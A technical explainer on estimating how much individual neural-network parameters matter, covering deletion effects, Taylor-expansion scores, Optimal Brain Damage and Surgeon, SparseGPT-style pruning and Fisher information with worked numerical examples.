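# Estimating How Much Individual Parameters Matter to a Model's Output

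## What it means for a parameter to matter to an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The digit recogniser that Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out to shrink in *Optimal Brain Damage* had about 2,600 parameters, and language models now have billions. Researchers who study parameter importance try to estimate how much each parameter contributes to the trained network's output. Engineers want to know this so they can delete the parameters that do little (pruning) or store them at lower precision (quantisation). Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want to know what a given parameter is for.

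Researchers have no agreed definition of what it means for a parameter to matter to an output. They use several scores, which are based on different ideas of importance and can rank the same parameters differently. A single artificial neuron is enough to introduce the mathematics behind these scores.

### A neuron with two parameters

Suppose a neuron estimates the probability that an email is spam. It has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, and two parameters, w_1 and w_2. It computes the weighted sum z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). If w_1 = 3 and w_2 = −1, then an email with inputs x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2 gives z = 1 and p = 0.731.

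The output function f(w) is the single number, here p, whose dependence on the parameters we want to study. We hold the input fixed and vary the parameters, which is the reverse of how people normally use a network.

The gradient, g, is the list of derivatives of f, one for each parameter, which measure how fast the output changes as that parameter changes. For this email it is (0.197, 0.393). The second parameter has the steeper slope because its input is twice as large. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries, −0.091 and −0.363, are each parameter's curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as that parameter moves. The off-diagonal entry, −0.182, is the rate at which the slope for w_1 changes as w_2 moves.

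Now delete a parameter. The deletion effect is

f(w with w_i = 0) − f(w),

with everything else left alone. Without w_1 the sum z drops to −2 and the probability to 0.119, so the deletion effect is −0.612. Without w_2 the probability rises to 0.953, an effect of +0.222. So the parameter with the gentler slope has by far the larger deletion effect, and already in this tiny case two reasonable measures disagree about which parameter comes first. (Zero is a convention, and some methods substitute other values.)

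### What it costs to measure

Le Cun and colleagues defined a parameter's saliency this way, as the change in the network's error when the parameter is deleted, but dismissed direct measurement as "prohibitively laborious". Direct measurement requires running the network on each input once with all parameters intact (a forward pass), then once more with each parameter deleted in turn.

Measuring the effect of deleting each parameter is impractical because language models have billions of them. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) worked with models of roughly 3, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Deleting each parameter of the smallest model in turn would take about three billion forward passes for one input. At an assumed thousand passes a second, that would take 35 days, and averaging over a thousand inputs would take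 95 years.

People who measure single weights therefore use small models, and even then they test only a sample of the weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took a random sample of the nonzero weights in four small language models and set them to zero one at a time. Two of the models had been trained in a way that forces most weights to exactly zero.

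Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the derivative for every parameter in one backward sweep, using about as much compute as a few forward passes. Measuring each parameter's importance exactly would take billions of passes, which is the practical reason most importance scores are estimates.

### The Taylor expansion

The standard way to turn derivatives into an estimate is the Taylor expansion. Write d for a change to the parameter vector. Then

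f(w + d) = f(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + R.

The gradient term, gᵀd, multiplies each parameter's slope by its change and adds up the results. The curvature term, ½ dᵀHd, adds up H_ij d_i d_j over every pair of parameters and halves the total. The remainder, R, contains all terms of third order and above.

To delete one parameter is to take the step d_i = −w_i and leave every other entry of d at zero, as the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) sets out. All the terms that involve other parameters drop away, which leaves

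deletion effect ≈ −w_i g_i + ½ w_i² H_ii.

Several well-known scores are this formula with parts omitted. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) compared four of these scores on individual weights, using an approximation to the Hessian.

| Score | Terms kept | Value for parameter i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times weight | Gradient term | −w_i g_i, often as an absolute value |
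| Optimal Brain Damage | Diagonal of the curvature term | ½ w_i² H_ii |
| Quadratic model of Laurent and colleagues | Both | Absolute value of −w_i g_i + ½ w_i² H_ii |
| Magnitude | Neither | w_i² |

Ranking parameters by magnitude gives the same order as Optimal Brain Damage if every parameter has the same curvature. Fisher information, which is computed from first derivatives, often replaces the Hessian in the curvature term. Integrated gradients do not fit the table because they add up slopes at many points along a path. Ablation needs no expansion.

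Dropping the gradient term is justified if the output function is the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and training has reached a minimum, because the slope is then zero in every direction. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a pruning method for language models, starts from this assumption but adds corrections because the term may not vanish in practice. Laurent and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a zero slope, since people often stop training early to avoid overfitting. The justification also does not apply to an output function that training did not minimise, such as the probability of one particular answer.

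The size of the step is the more serious problem. Laurent and colleagues note that the error of the linear estimate grows with the square of the step and that of the quadratic estimate with its cube, so both are reliable only close to the current parameters. *Magnificent Minified Models* (2023) makes the same point about deletion, where moving a parameter all the way to zero is often a large change.

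| Parameter deleted | Measured effect | Gradient term only | Gradient and curvature terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 = 3 | −0.612 | −0.590 | −0.999 |
| w_2 = −1 | +0.222 | +0.393 | +0.212 |

Including curvature corrects the estimate for w_2 but makes the one for w_1 much worse. An effect of −0.999 would put the probability at −0.268, which is impossible. Adding more terms improves the estimate when the step is small enough, but deleting a parameter may be too large a step.

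The size of the Hessian is also a problem. Le Cun and colleagues counted about 6.5 million entries for their 2,600 parameters. For a model with three billion parameters, the Hessian has about 9 × 10^18 entries. Scores that use curvature therefore keep only the diagonal or a compressed approximation.

### Four choices that come before the method

The answer also depends on decisions that people make, or inherit without noticing, before they pick any score.

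How much a parameter matters depends partly on the output function. One option is the neuron's logit, its raw score z before squashing. Deleting w_1 lowers the logit by 3 and deleting w_2 raises it by 2, so w_1 matters one and a half times as much on this measure. If the email is spam and the output function is instead the loss, −log p, deleting w_1 raises the loss by 1.81 and deleting w_2 lowers it by 0.26, a ratio of nearly seven. For language models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim recorded both the change in loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of next-word probabilities has moved. Because the divergence is never negative, a weight that helps on some words and hurts on others can have almost no net effect on the loss and still show up clearly in the divergence.

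How much a parameter matters also depends on whether we measure its effect on one example or average over many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a weight in a model of Python code whose deletion changes the average loss by just 0.00042. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" recovers the entire effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none. The average combines the size of a weight's effect with how often that effect occurs, so a ranking for one prompt can look quite different from a ranking for a corpus.

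The sign of an effect also matters, especially when averaging, because positive and negative effects can cancel. If x_1 were −1 instead of 1, deleting w_1 would add 3 to the logit rather than subtract 3. Over those two emails, the average signed effect is zero and the average absolute effect is 3. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) tested which version works better for pruning, using an image classifier retrained to recognise 200 species of bird. They measured the effect of removing each of the network's 4,224 feature maps, the grids of values that individual convolutional filters produce, and then pruned the maps in order without retraining. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute effect first preserved accuracy better than removing those with the lowest signed loss change first, which starts with maps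 that seemed to do harm. They attributed this to instability from accumulating many individually large changes, even ones that each looked like an improvement.

Squares and absolute values rank individual effects in the same order, but their sums over several examples can rank parameters differently. Effects of 3 and 0 on two examples have a smaller sum than effects of 2 and 2, but a larger sum of squares. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, point out that taking absolute values or squares also changes the target. A signed score identifies the weights whose removal would leave the loss lowest, while an absolute or squared score identifies those whose removal would change the loss least in either direction.

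The last choice is whether to remove parameters individually or in groups. Deleting both of the neuron's parameters moves the probability to 0.5, an effect of −0.231, while their separate effects add up to −0.390. The difference of 0.159 is the interaction, which a list of single-parameter effects leaves out. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025), which scores whole units of a network, treats the sum of the single-removal effects as the leading part of the joint loss change and adds interaction terms. Interactions are not always large enough to change a pruning decision. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) tried every combination of filters in the first layer of a small image network and found that, for a small number of removals, the best combination was not significantly better than removing the least harmful filter one at a time.

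Scoring a group of parameters also requires a way to combine their individual values. Given a gradient-times-weight value for each parameter in a filter, one can add the values and then square the sum, or square each value and then add. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues found that adding first correlated very poorly with the measured importance of large groups, because average gradients shrink towards zero as training converges. A filter with more weights also tends to get a larger total, so the score needs a correction for size. Persand and colleagues built 396 pruning scores from different combinations of such choices and tested them on image networks. The method of combining values within a channel and the correction for size both had a large effect on the results, and the best combination differed between networks.

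The word "parameter" can mislead. In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues explain that it may mean one weight, one convolutional kernel or all the kernels that compute a feature map, and that their experiments concern feature maps. A good result for feature maps is weak evidence about single weights, because single weights have smaller effects and there are far more of them to rank.

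### The oracle ranking and rank correlation

An oracle ranking orders the parameters, or filters, by the measured effect of deleting each one. Researchers usually judge scores that take less computation against this ranking. The ranking depends on all four choices, so it can differ between the loss and a logit, or between signed and absolute effects. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) questions whether the ranking should be called an oracle for a pruned network's final performance.

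Researchers compare a score with the oracle using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, not their sizes. Here are five imaginary parameters.

| Parameter | Measured effect | Oracle rank | Cheap score | Score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | 0.40 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| D | 0.02 | 4 | 0.01 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 |

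Spearman's version squares the difference between the two ranks of each item, adds up the squares, multiplies by 6, divides by N(N² − 1), where N is the number of items, and subtracts the result from 1. Four of the five items are out by one place, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total number of pairs. The score puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both versions run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with values near 0 for unrelated orders, but the example shows that Spearman and Kendall figures are not interchangeable.

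A single correlation can hide differences that matter to a user. If five parameters are ranked A to E from most to least important, swapping only A and B gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the original ranking, and so does swapping only D and E. The first swap changes which parameter ranks highest, so it matters more to someone looking for the few critical weights, while the second matters more to someone pruning the least important ones.

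The measurements are also least reliable at the bottom of the list. In all four models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, the effects of single weights on the loss ranged from above one thousandth to below one millionth, and the smallest were indistinguishable from numerical noise. The oracle order among weights with such small effects is partly arbitrary, so even a perfect scoring method could not reproduce it.

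### Five views of importance

Existing scores reflect five views of what makes a parameter matter. On the local-slope view, a parameter matters if a very small change to it would change the output. On the curvature view, it matters if training has left it at a value where the loss rises steeply in either direction. On the output-distribution view, it matters if changing it shifts the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, regardless of which one is correct. Path methods move the parameters from a baseline setting to their trained values and credit each parameter with its share of the change in output along the way. On the removal view, a parameter matters if removing it changes the output.

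In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) find that perturbations, gradients and linear approximations also underlie methods that trace an output to input features, training examples, or components such as neurons and layers. For individual weights, only measured removal directly shows the effect of deletion. The other four views either estimate that effect or measure something else, so a poor match with the oracle ranking is a failure only for a score intended to estimate it.

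## Curvature as importance: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1989 Le Cun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage, a score that uses curvature to measure importance. In 1992 Hassibi and Stork proposed an alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. Their method also adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate for each deletion. Both methods score individual parameters, and many current methods for pruning language models derive from them.

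### Deriving Optimal Brain Damage

If we separate the diagonal of the Hessian from its other entries, the Taylor expansion of the loss has four parts:

change in loss = Σ_i g_i d_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii d_i² + ½ Σ_i≠j H_ij d_i d_j + R.

Le Cun and colleagues keep only the part with the diagonal entries H_ii. They drop the gradient terms by assuming that training has reached a local minimum, where every slope is zero (the extremal assumption). They drop the off-diagonal terms by assuming that deleting several parameters raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects (the diagonal assumption). They drop R by assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic, so that it still curves like a parabola over a step as long as a deletion (the quadratic assumption). Setting d_i = −w_i then gives the saliency:

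s_i = ½ H_ii w_i².

A parameter of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a parameter of 0.2 with a curvature of 5 has a saliency of 0.1. Pruning by saliency would therefore delete the larger parameter first, whereas pruning by magnitude would delete the smaller one. At a local minimum no H_ii can be negative, so the estimated change in training loss from deleting a parameter is never negative.

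The diagonal assumption introduces no error when we delete one parameter, because the off-diagonal terms then vanish. It matters when we use one list of scores to delete many parameters. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which scores whole units of a network, explains why the assumption is convenient. With diagonal curvature the scores add up, so the best k units to delete are the k with the smallest scores, and we can find them by sorting. The best set of k may not contain the best single unit once off-diagonal terms are included.

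Computing the diagonal also takes little computation, of the same order as computing the gradient. Suppose a connection with weight w_ij carries the output x_j of unit j into unit i, and a_i is the weighted sum that unit i receives. Raising w_ij by some amount raises a_i by x_j times that amount, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to w_ij equals the second derivative with respect to a_i times x_j². The same second derivative with respect to a_i can therefore be used for every weight into unit i. Le Cun and colleagues calculate these per-unit derivatives at the output layer and pass them back layer by layer, much as backpropagation passes back first derivatives.

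### The digit network

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on about 9,300 examples to read handwritten and printed digits. It had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 parameters, because many connections shared a parameter. They deleted parameters in order of saliency, setting each to zero and freezing it there. This raised the training loss much less than deleting parameters in order of magnitude did. Random deletion raised it so much that they could not draw its curve on the same scale.

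Le Cun and colleagues also compared the predicted rise in the loss with the measured one. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to off-diagonal terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to terms above second order, which matter more once larger parameters are deleted. The agreement is good evidence that the assumptions hold for a moderate number of deletions in this network. It is weaker evidence about individual parameters, because the prediction was the sum of all the deleted parameters' saliencies, and errors in individual saliencies could have cancelled.

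When they retrained the network after pruning, performance on both the training and the test examples stayed almost the same up to about 1,500 deletions, or 60% of the parameters. The deleted parameters may still have contributed to the original network's output, because retraining adjusted the remaining 1,100 or so to compensate for their removal.

Le Cun and colleagues also pruned an earlier version of the network, which had 10,000 parameters. Charts of the saliencies showed several large groups of expendable parameters, and they removed the whole second-to-last layer, halving the parameter count. The mean squared error, which training had minimised, rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new examples. Yet the network classified slightly more test digits correctly than before, so whether the layer was useful depended on the measure of performance. They took the result as a sign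 that mean squared error was not the best objective for the task.

### Deriving Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork accepted the extremal and quadratic assumptions but rejected the diagonal one. They wrote that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had examined, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. They therefore kept the whole matrix, and when they deleted parameter q, they adjusted all the other parameters to minimize the increase in error.

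In symbols, we want the change d that minimises ½ dᵀHd subject to d_q = −w_q. The standard tool for minimising something under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the constraint:

½ dᵀHd + λ(d_q + w_q).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives Hd + λe_q = 0, where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. So d = −λH⁻¹e_q. The entry of this vector in position q is −λ[H⁻¹]_qq, and the constraint requires it to equal −w_q, which fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. Putting that value back gives the compensating update and the new saliency:

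d = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

s_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/H_qq, so the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage and the other parameters don't change. Otherwise, the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is never larger than the Optimal Brain Damage one, because leaving the other parameters unchanged is always a permitted adjustment.

### An example with correlated parameters

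Suppose a neuron outputs a plain weighted sum of three inputs, and the loss is half its average squared error. H_ij is then the average product of inputs i and j over the data. Each input has an average square of 1. The first two inputs are near duplicates, with an average product of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to both. Training has reached the minimum at w = (1, 1, 0.5).

The diagonal score is ½w_i², since every curvature is 1. The full score uses the inverse Hessian, whose first two diagonal entries are 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26 and whose third is 1.

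| Parameter | Value | Diagonal score | Full score | What moves to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | w_2 rises to 1.9 |
| w_2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | w_1 rises to 1.9 |
| w_3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Nothing |

The diagonal score selects w_3 for deletion, while the full score selects w_1 or w_2. Neither score contains any approximation error, because this loss is exactly quadratic. They disagree because the diagonal score measures the deletion effect, while the full score measures the rise in the loss that remains after the other parameters have adjusted. Deleting w_1 without adjusting the other parameters damages the network, but w_2 receives nearly the same input, so adjusting it can compensate for most of the damage.

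The full score suits an engineer who will adjust the network after pruning. A researcher who wants to know which parameters the trained network is using needs the deletion effect instead, because the full score can be low for a parameter in use if adjusting other parameters would compensate for its removal.

The full score also changes after each deletion. After w_1 is deleted and w_2 is adjusted to 1.9, deleting w_2 raises the loss by a further 1.805, for a total of 1.9. Deleting the two parameters with the lowest scores therefore raises the loss about fifteen times as much as deleting w_3. Hassibi and Stork recompute the inverse Hessian after every deletion for this reason. Another remedy is to score groups directly, and *S$^3$* (2026) gives both the diagonal and full saliencies for blocks of weights. For the block containing w_1 and w_2, the diagonal version adds the separate scores to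 get 1.0, while the full version gives the correct 1.9.

The sign of the off-diagonal entry matters too. If it were −0.9, the contributions of w_1 and w_2 would largely cancel, and deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.1, a tenth of what the diagonal scores predict.

### Tests of Optimal Brain Surgeon

Inverting the Hessian takes the most computation. Hassibi and Stork approximate the matrix by an average of products of first derivatives, which is closely related to Fisher information, and update its inverse one training example at a time. This avoids a full inversion, but the computation for each example still grows with the square of the number of parameters, so their networks were small.

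The smallest network had nine weights and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Hassibi and Stork trained it to zero error, then compared which weight each method would delete. Magnitude pruning chose a weight into the output unit. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon chose different weights into the hidden units. After deletion by magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage, the network could no longer compute XOR, even with retraining. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its chosen weight and updated the others, the network still made no errors. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting points, the older methods sometimes chose a suitable weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

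A nine-weight network has almost no redundant weights, so deleting the wrong one does far more damage than it would in a large network. The test also measures how well the network can perform after the other weights have adjusted, which is what Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates. It does not show that Optimal Brain Damage misjudged the immediate effect of deleting a weight.

Hassibi and Stork then pruned networks for the MONK's problems, three small classification benchmarks built from logical rules. They compared the pruned networks with ones that another group had trained using weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

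| Problem | Weights with weight decay | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

These large reductions did not hurt accuracy, but they do not show how the two curvature scores compare. In a 1993 follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared them by training a 64-weight network to separate two overlapping categories of points and pruning it both ways, retraining after each deletion by Optimal Brain Damage. At first, Optimal Brain Damage gave a slightly lower training error. The researchers explained that they had stopped training before the network quite reached a minimum, because getting there took too long, so retraining still lowered the error. Optimal Brain Surgeon then had the lower training error until the 24th deletion, when it began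 to do badly, possibly because the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate. On new examples, its error fell steadily through 22 deletions, while the error with Optimal Brain Damage tended to rise.

Hassibi and colleagues found a similar gap on a network that controlled a voltage in a photocopier. After pruning from 65 weights to 34, the test error was 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage, compared with 0.0124 before pruning. The experiments compare whole procedures rather than just the rankings, so part of the gap may come from the retraining, which they suspected made the network overfit.

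They also tried to save computation by keeping only five directions of the inverse Hessian. The discarded parts of the matrix evidently mattered, because this version left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the MONK's problems, while the full method left 14, 16 and 4 in the same experiment.

### When the gradient does not vanish

The main objection to both methods is that their extremal assumption, that the gradient is zero, fails for an output that training did not minimise, such as a logit. Even the loss on a single training example can have a large gradient at the minimum of the total loss, if the gradients from other examples cancel it. An estimate of which parameters matter to one chosen output therefore has to keep the gradient term.

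The spam neuron from the previous section has the logit w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, which is linear in each parameter, so every second derivative is zero. Optimal Brain Damage applied to this logit gives both parameters a score of zero, although deleting them changes the logit by −3 and +2 respectively. The gradient term, which the method discards, gives both effects exactly. The same problem occurs in networks whose units all use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. As any one weight varies, each logit follows a series of straight segments, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere.

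The curvature of the spam probability is negative. The curvature term alone predicts changes of −0.41 and −0.18, but the measured effects are −0.61 and +0.22, so the prediction for w_2 has the wrong sign.

One fix is to choose an output function that is at a minimum at the trained parameters. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) use what they call a behavioural loss, which is half the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. This loss is never negative and is zero when the network is unchanged, so its gradient is zero at the trained parameters even if training had not converged. They apply Optimal Brain Damage to the Hessian of this loss.

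The repair has an odd consequence for a single output on a single input. The behavioural loss is then ½(f(w + d) − f(w))², and its Hessian at the trained parameters has entries g_i g_j. The saliency becomes

½ H_ii w_i² = ½ (w_i g_i)²,

which is half the square of gradient times weight. So once we correct the extremal assumption for one output, the curvature score ranks parameters exactly as the absolute first-order score does. It also inherits the errors of that score, since it can be no more accurate than a straight-line estimate of the output.

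Optimal Brain Surgeon does worse here. If we delete w_1 from the spam neuron, changing w_2 from −1 to 0.5 restores the logit to exactly 1, and if we delete w_2, changing w_1 from 3 to 1 does the same. With only one output to preserve, the remaining parameter can always compensate for the deleted one, so both have a compensated importance of zero. Importance after adjustment is informative only when the adjustment has to preserve many outputs at once.

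Researchers who prune for the training loss mostly still make the extremal assumption. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), which applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to the singular values of weight matrices, assumes the gradient is negligible. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) writes out the gradient term and then drops it, citing Optimal Brain Damage. It also divides the saliency by |w_i| to get a penalty per unit of distance, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a parameter of 2 with curvature 1 has a saliency of 2, and a parameter of 0.5 with curvature 5 has a saliency of 0.625. Dividing by |w_i| gives 1 and 1.25, so the second parameter now ranks higher.

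*First-Order Error Matters* (2025) assumes that the original weights are at a minimum, but drops this assumption once the weights have moved. It concerns quantisation methods that round some weights and move the others to compensate. The moved weights are no longer at the minimum, so the gradient there is not zero. The paper's method adds a first-order term to account for this, and estimates the gradient as proportional to the distance the weights have moved.

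### SparseGPT and the layer-wise version

Computing the full inverse Hessian is infeasible for a language model, so researchers instead tried to preserve each layer's output rather than the model's loss. For a layer that multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W, they look for a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimizes the squared difference between WX and ŴX. This error is exactly quadratic in Ŵ. Like the behavioural loss, it is zero at the trained weights, so its gradient there is zero by construction.

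In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) used this version to prune models with up to 176 billion parameters. Each row of W holds the weights into one output unit and forms a separate problem with Hessian XXᵀ, like the three-input neuron above. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for such a row. But different rows lose different weights, so each would need its own series of matrix inversions. Frantar and Alistarh go through the columns from left to right and let only the weights further right compensate for a deletion, so all the rows can share one series of inverses. The compensation is less complete, but the method prunes a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU. *ROSE* (2026) changes the fixed order of the columns to improve accuracy, and *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) applies the layer-wise approach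 to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves.

With half its weights removed, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 8.21 on a standard text collection, compared with 8.35 for the full model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Using magnitude pruning to remove half the weights gave a perplexity of about 43,000.

A better ranking of the weights explains at most part of this. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, Frantar and Alistarh also report results for AdaPrune, which chooses which weights to remove by magnitude and then adjusts the rest.

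| Method, with half the weights removed | Choice of weights | Adjusts the rest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | – | 14.62 |
| Magnitude pruning | Magnitude | No | About 17,000 |
| AdaPrune | Magnitude | Yes | 32.52 |
| SparseGPT | Inverse Hessian | Yes | 17.46 |

Adjustment alone lowers the perplexity from about 17,000 to 32.52. Some mixture of better choices and better adjustment lowers it further to 17.46, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

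The layer-wise score also captures only part of a weight's importance to the model's output, because its Hessian depends only on the inputs to the layer. Frantar and Alistarh note that [H⁻¹]_jj is the same for every row within one column of W, so the score ranks the weights in that column by magnitude. Two equal weights in the same column get the same score even if one feeds a unit that strongly affects the model's output and the other feeds a unit that has no effect on it.

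A score that uses the training loss might do better, since it takes the later layers into account. Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MOONSHOT* by changing the loss that several pruning methods are designed to preserve. They estimated the curvature of the training loss from squared gradients and assumed its slope was zero.

| Model and method | Share of weights removed | Measure | Training-loss curvature | Layer-wise error |
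|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SparseGPT | 50% | Perplexity (lower is better) | 29.14 | 27.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wanda | 50% | Perplexity (lower is better) | 30.48 | 35.71 |
| DeiT-Tiny, CAP | 60% | Accuracy (higher is better) | 62.28% | 54.18% |
| ResNet-50, OBC | 50% | Accuracy (higher is better) | 50.88% | 76.63% |

Neither loss is consistently better. The same language model does better with the layer-wise error when pruned with SparseGPT, and with the training loss when pruned with Wanda, another pruning method. (The ResNet-50 figure for the training loss varied greatly between runs, so the size of that gap means little.) Afriat and colleagues got better results by combining the two losses, which suggests that each measures something the other doesn't.

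### Optimal Brain Apoptosis and the cross terms

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, put the off-diagonal terms back without inverting anything. Their score for parameter i is

Σ_j H_ij w_i w_j,

which adds up the interactions between that parameter and the others. They obtain it from a Hessian-vector product, a way of multiplying the Hessian by a chosen list of numbers without ever writing the matrix down. Their theorems work out the product for pairs of parameters in different layers, first for layers that feed one another and then for layers whose outputs meet in a multiplication, as happens in a transformer's attention mechanism.

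Summed over all parameters, the score gives wᵀHw, which is twice the curvature estimate of the change in loss from setting every parameter to zero at once. Each parameter's share of that total includes interactions with parameters that pruning will leave in place, so the score is neither the deletion effect nor the importance after adjustment. In the three-parameter example, the scores are 1.9, 1.9 and 0.25. If the off-diagonal entry were −0.9, they would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. Someone using the score would then delete w_1 before w_3, even though deleting w_1 alone raises the loss by 0.5 and deleting w_3 alone raises it by only 0.125.

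Optimal Brain Apoptosis did well when Sun and colleagues used it to remove individual weights from image classifiers. With 90% of its weights removed, a ResNet-20 network had an accuracy of 86.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 67.0% under magnitude pruning and 79.3% under CHITA++, a recent method that searches for good combinations of weights to delete. On ImageNet, a much larger set, CHITA++ did better when half of a ResNet-50 network's weights were removed (76.0% against 73.4%), but Optimal Brain Apoptosis did better when 80% were removed (47.1% against 26.2%).

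In the same tests, Optimal Brain Damage's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing, at the first step, when only a tenth of the weights had been removed. This is surprising because its predictions for the digit network held for removals of up to 30%. Sun and colleagues found that some weights had a gradient of exactly zero, which made their importance impossible to judge, so they added each weight's magnitude to their own score. If the version of Optimal Brain Damage they tested had no such addition, it could have deleted large weights whose estimated curvature happened to be zero, which might explain the drop in accuracy. The addition also makes it unclear how much of the success of Optimal Brain Apoptosis comes from the cross terms and how much from magnitude.

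### Redundancy that single weights do not show

Even a perfect Hessian may not help much if we score parameters one at a time. Matveev and colleagues studied this with small networks that learned to imitate another small network, the teacher. They had chosen the teacher's width, so they knew how many neurons the task required. They then counted how many directions in parameter space an imitator needs to perform well, where a direction is a combination of changes to many parameters. They found the directions from the Hessian of the behavioural loss, starting with the steepest.

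While the imitator was narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron added 21 parameters and 10.8 necessary directions. Once it was wider than the teacher, each extra neuron added only 1.7 necessary directions, so most of the new parameters were redundant. Yet Optimal Brain Damage, magnitude pruning and removing whole neurons all had to keep more parameters as the imitator widened. Matveev and colleagues conclude that the redundant directions do not line up with individual weights or neurons. In the three-parameter example, the loss is nearly flat if w_1 falls while w_2 rises by the same amount, but steep if either changes alone, so both weights get high diagonal scores and neither looks removable.

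The comparison somewhat favors the directions, since storing even one of them takes as many numbers as the network has parameters. The networks were also small, and the main experiments allowed no retraining. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the number of necessary directions did not level off as the networks got wider, although it stayed below the number of parameters that any pruning method kept. Matveev and colleagues closed much of the gap by refitting the pruned networks' output weights.

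## Change in the output distribution as importance: Fisher information

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon measure how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights, and both are inaccurate when the loss also has a slope there. Fisher information avoids this problem by instead measuring how far the model's output probabilities move when a parameter changes, whichever answer is correct. Statisticians devised it to measure how much information an observation provides about an unknown parameter. In a neural network, it gives one value per weight.

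### Defining Fisher information

Let p_w(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters w gives to output y on input x, and let u_i be the derivative of log p_w(y | x) with respect to parameter i. The Fisher matrix F has the entries

F_ij = average of u_i u_j,

where x comes from the data and y is a random draw from the model's own probabilities for that x. The diagonal entry F_ii is the average of u_i².

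To see what F measures, we can move the parameters by d and compare the new probabilities with the old ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log p_w(y | x) − log p_w+d(y | x), with y again drawn from the original model. Its Taylor expansion has no gradient term, because the probabilities add up to 1 at every setting of the parameters, which forces the average of each u_i to be zero. The curvature term contains the average of minus the second derivative of log p_w. That second derivative is −u_i u_j plus a part that averages to zero for the same reason, so the average is F_ij and

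KL divergence ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) states that, of two small parameter changes of equal size, the one along a direction with more Fisher information changes the output distribution more.

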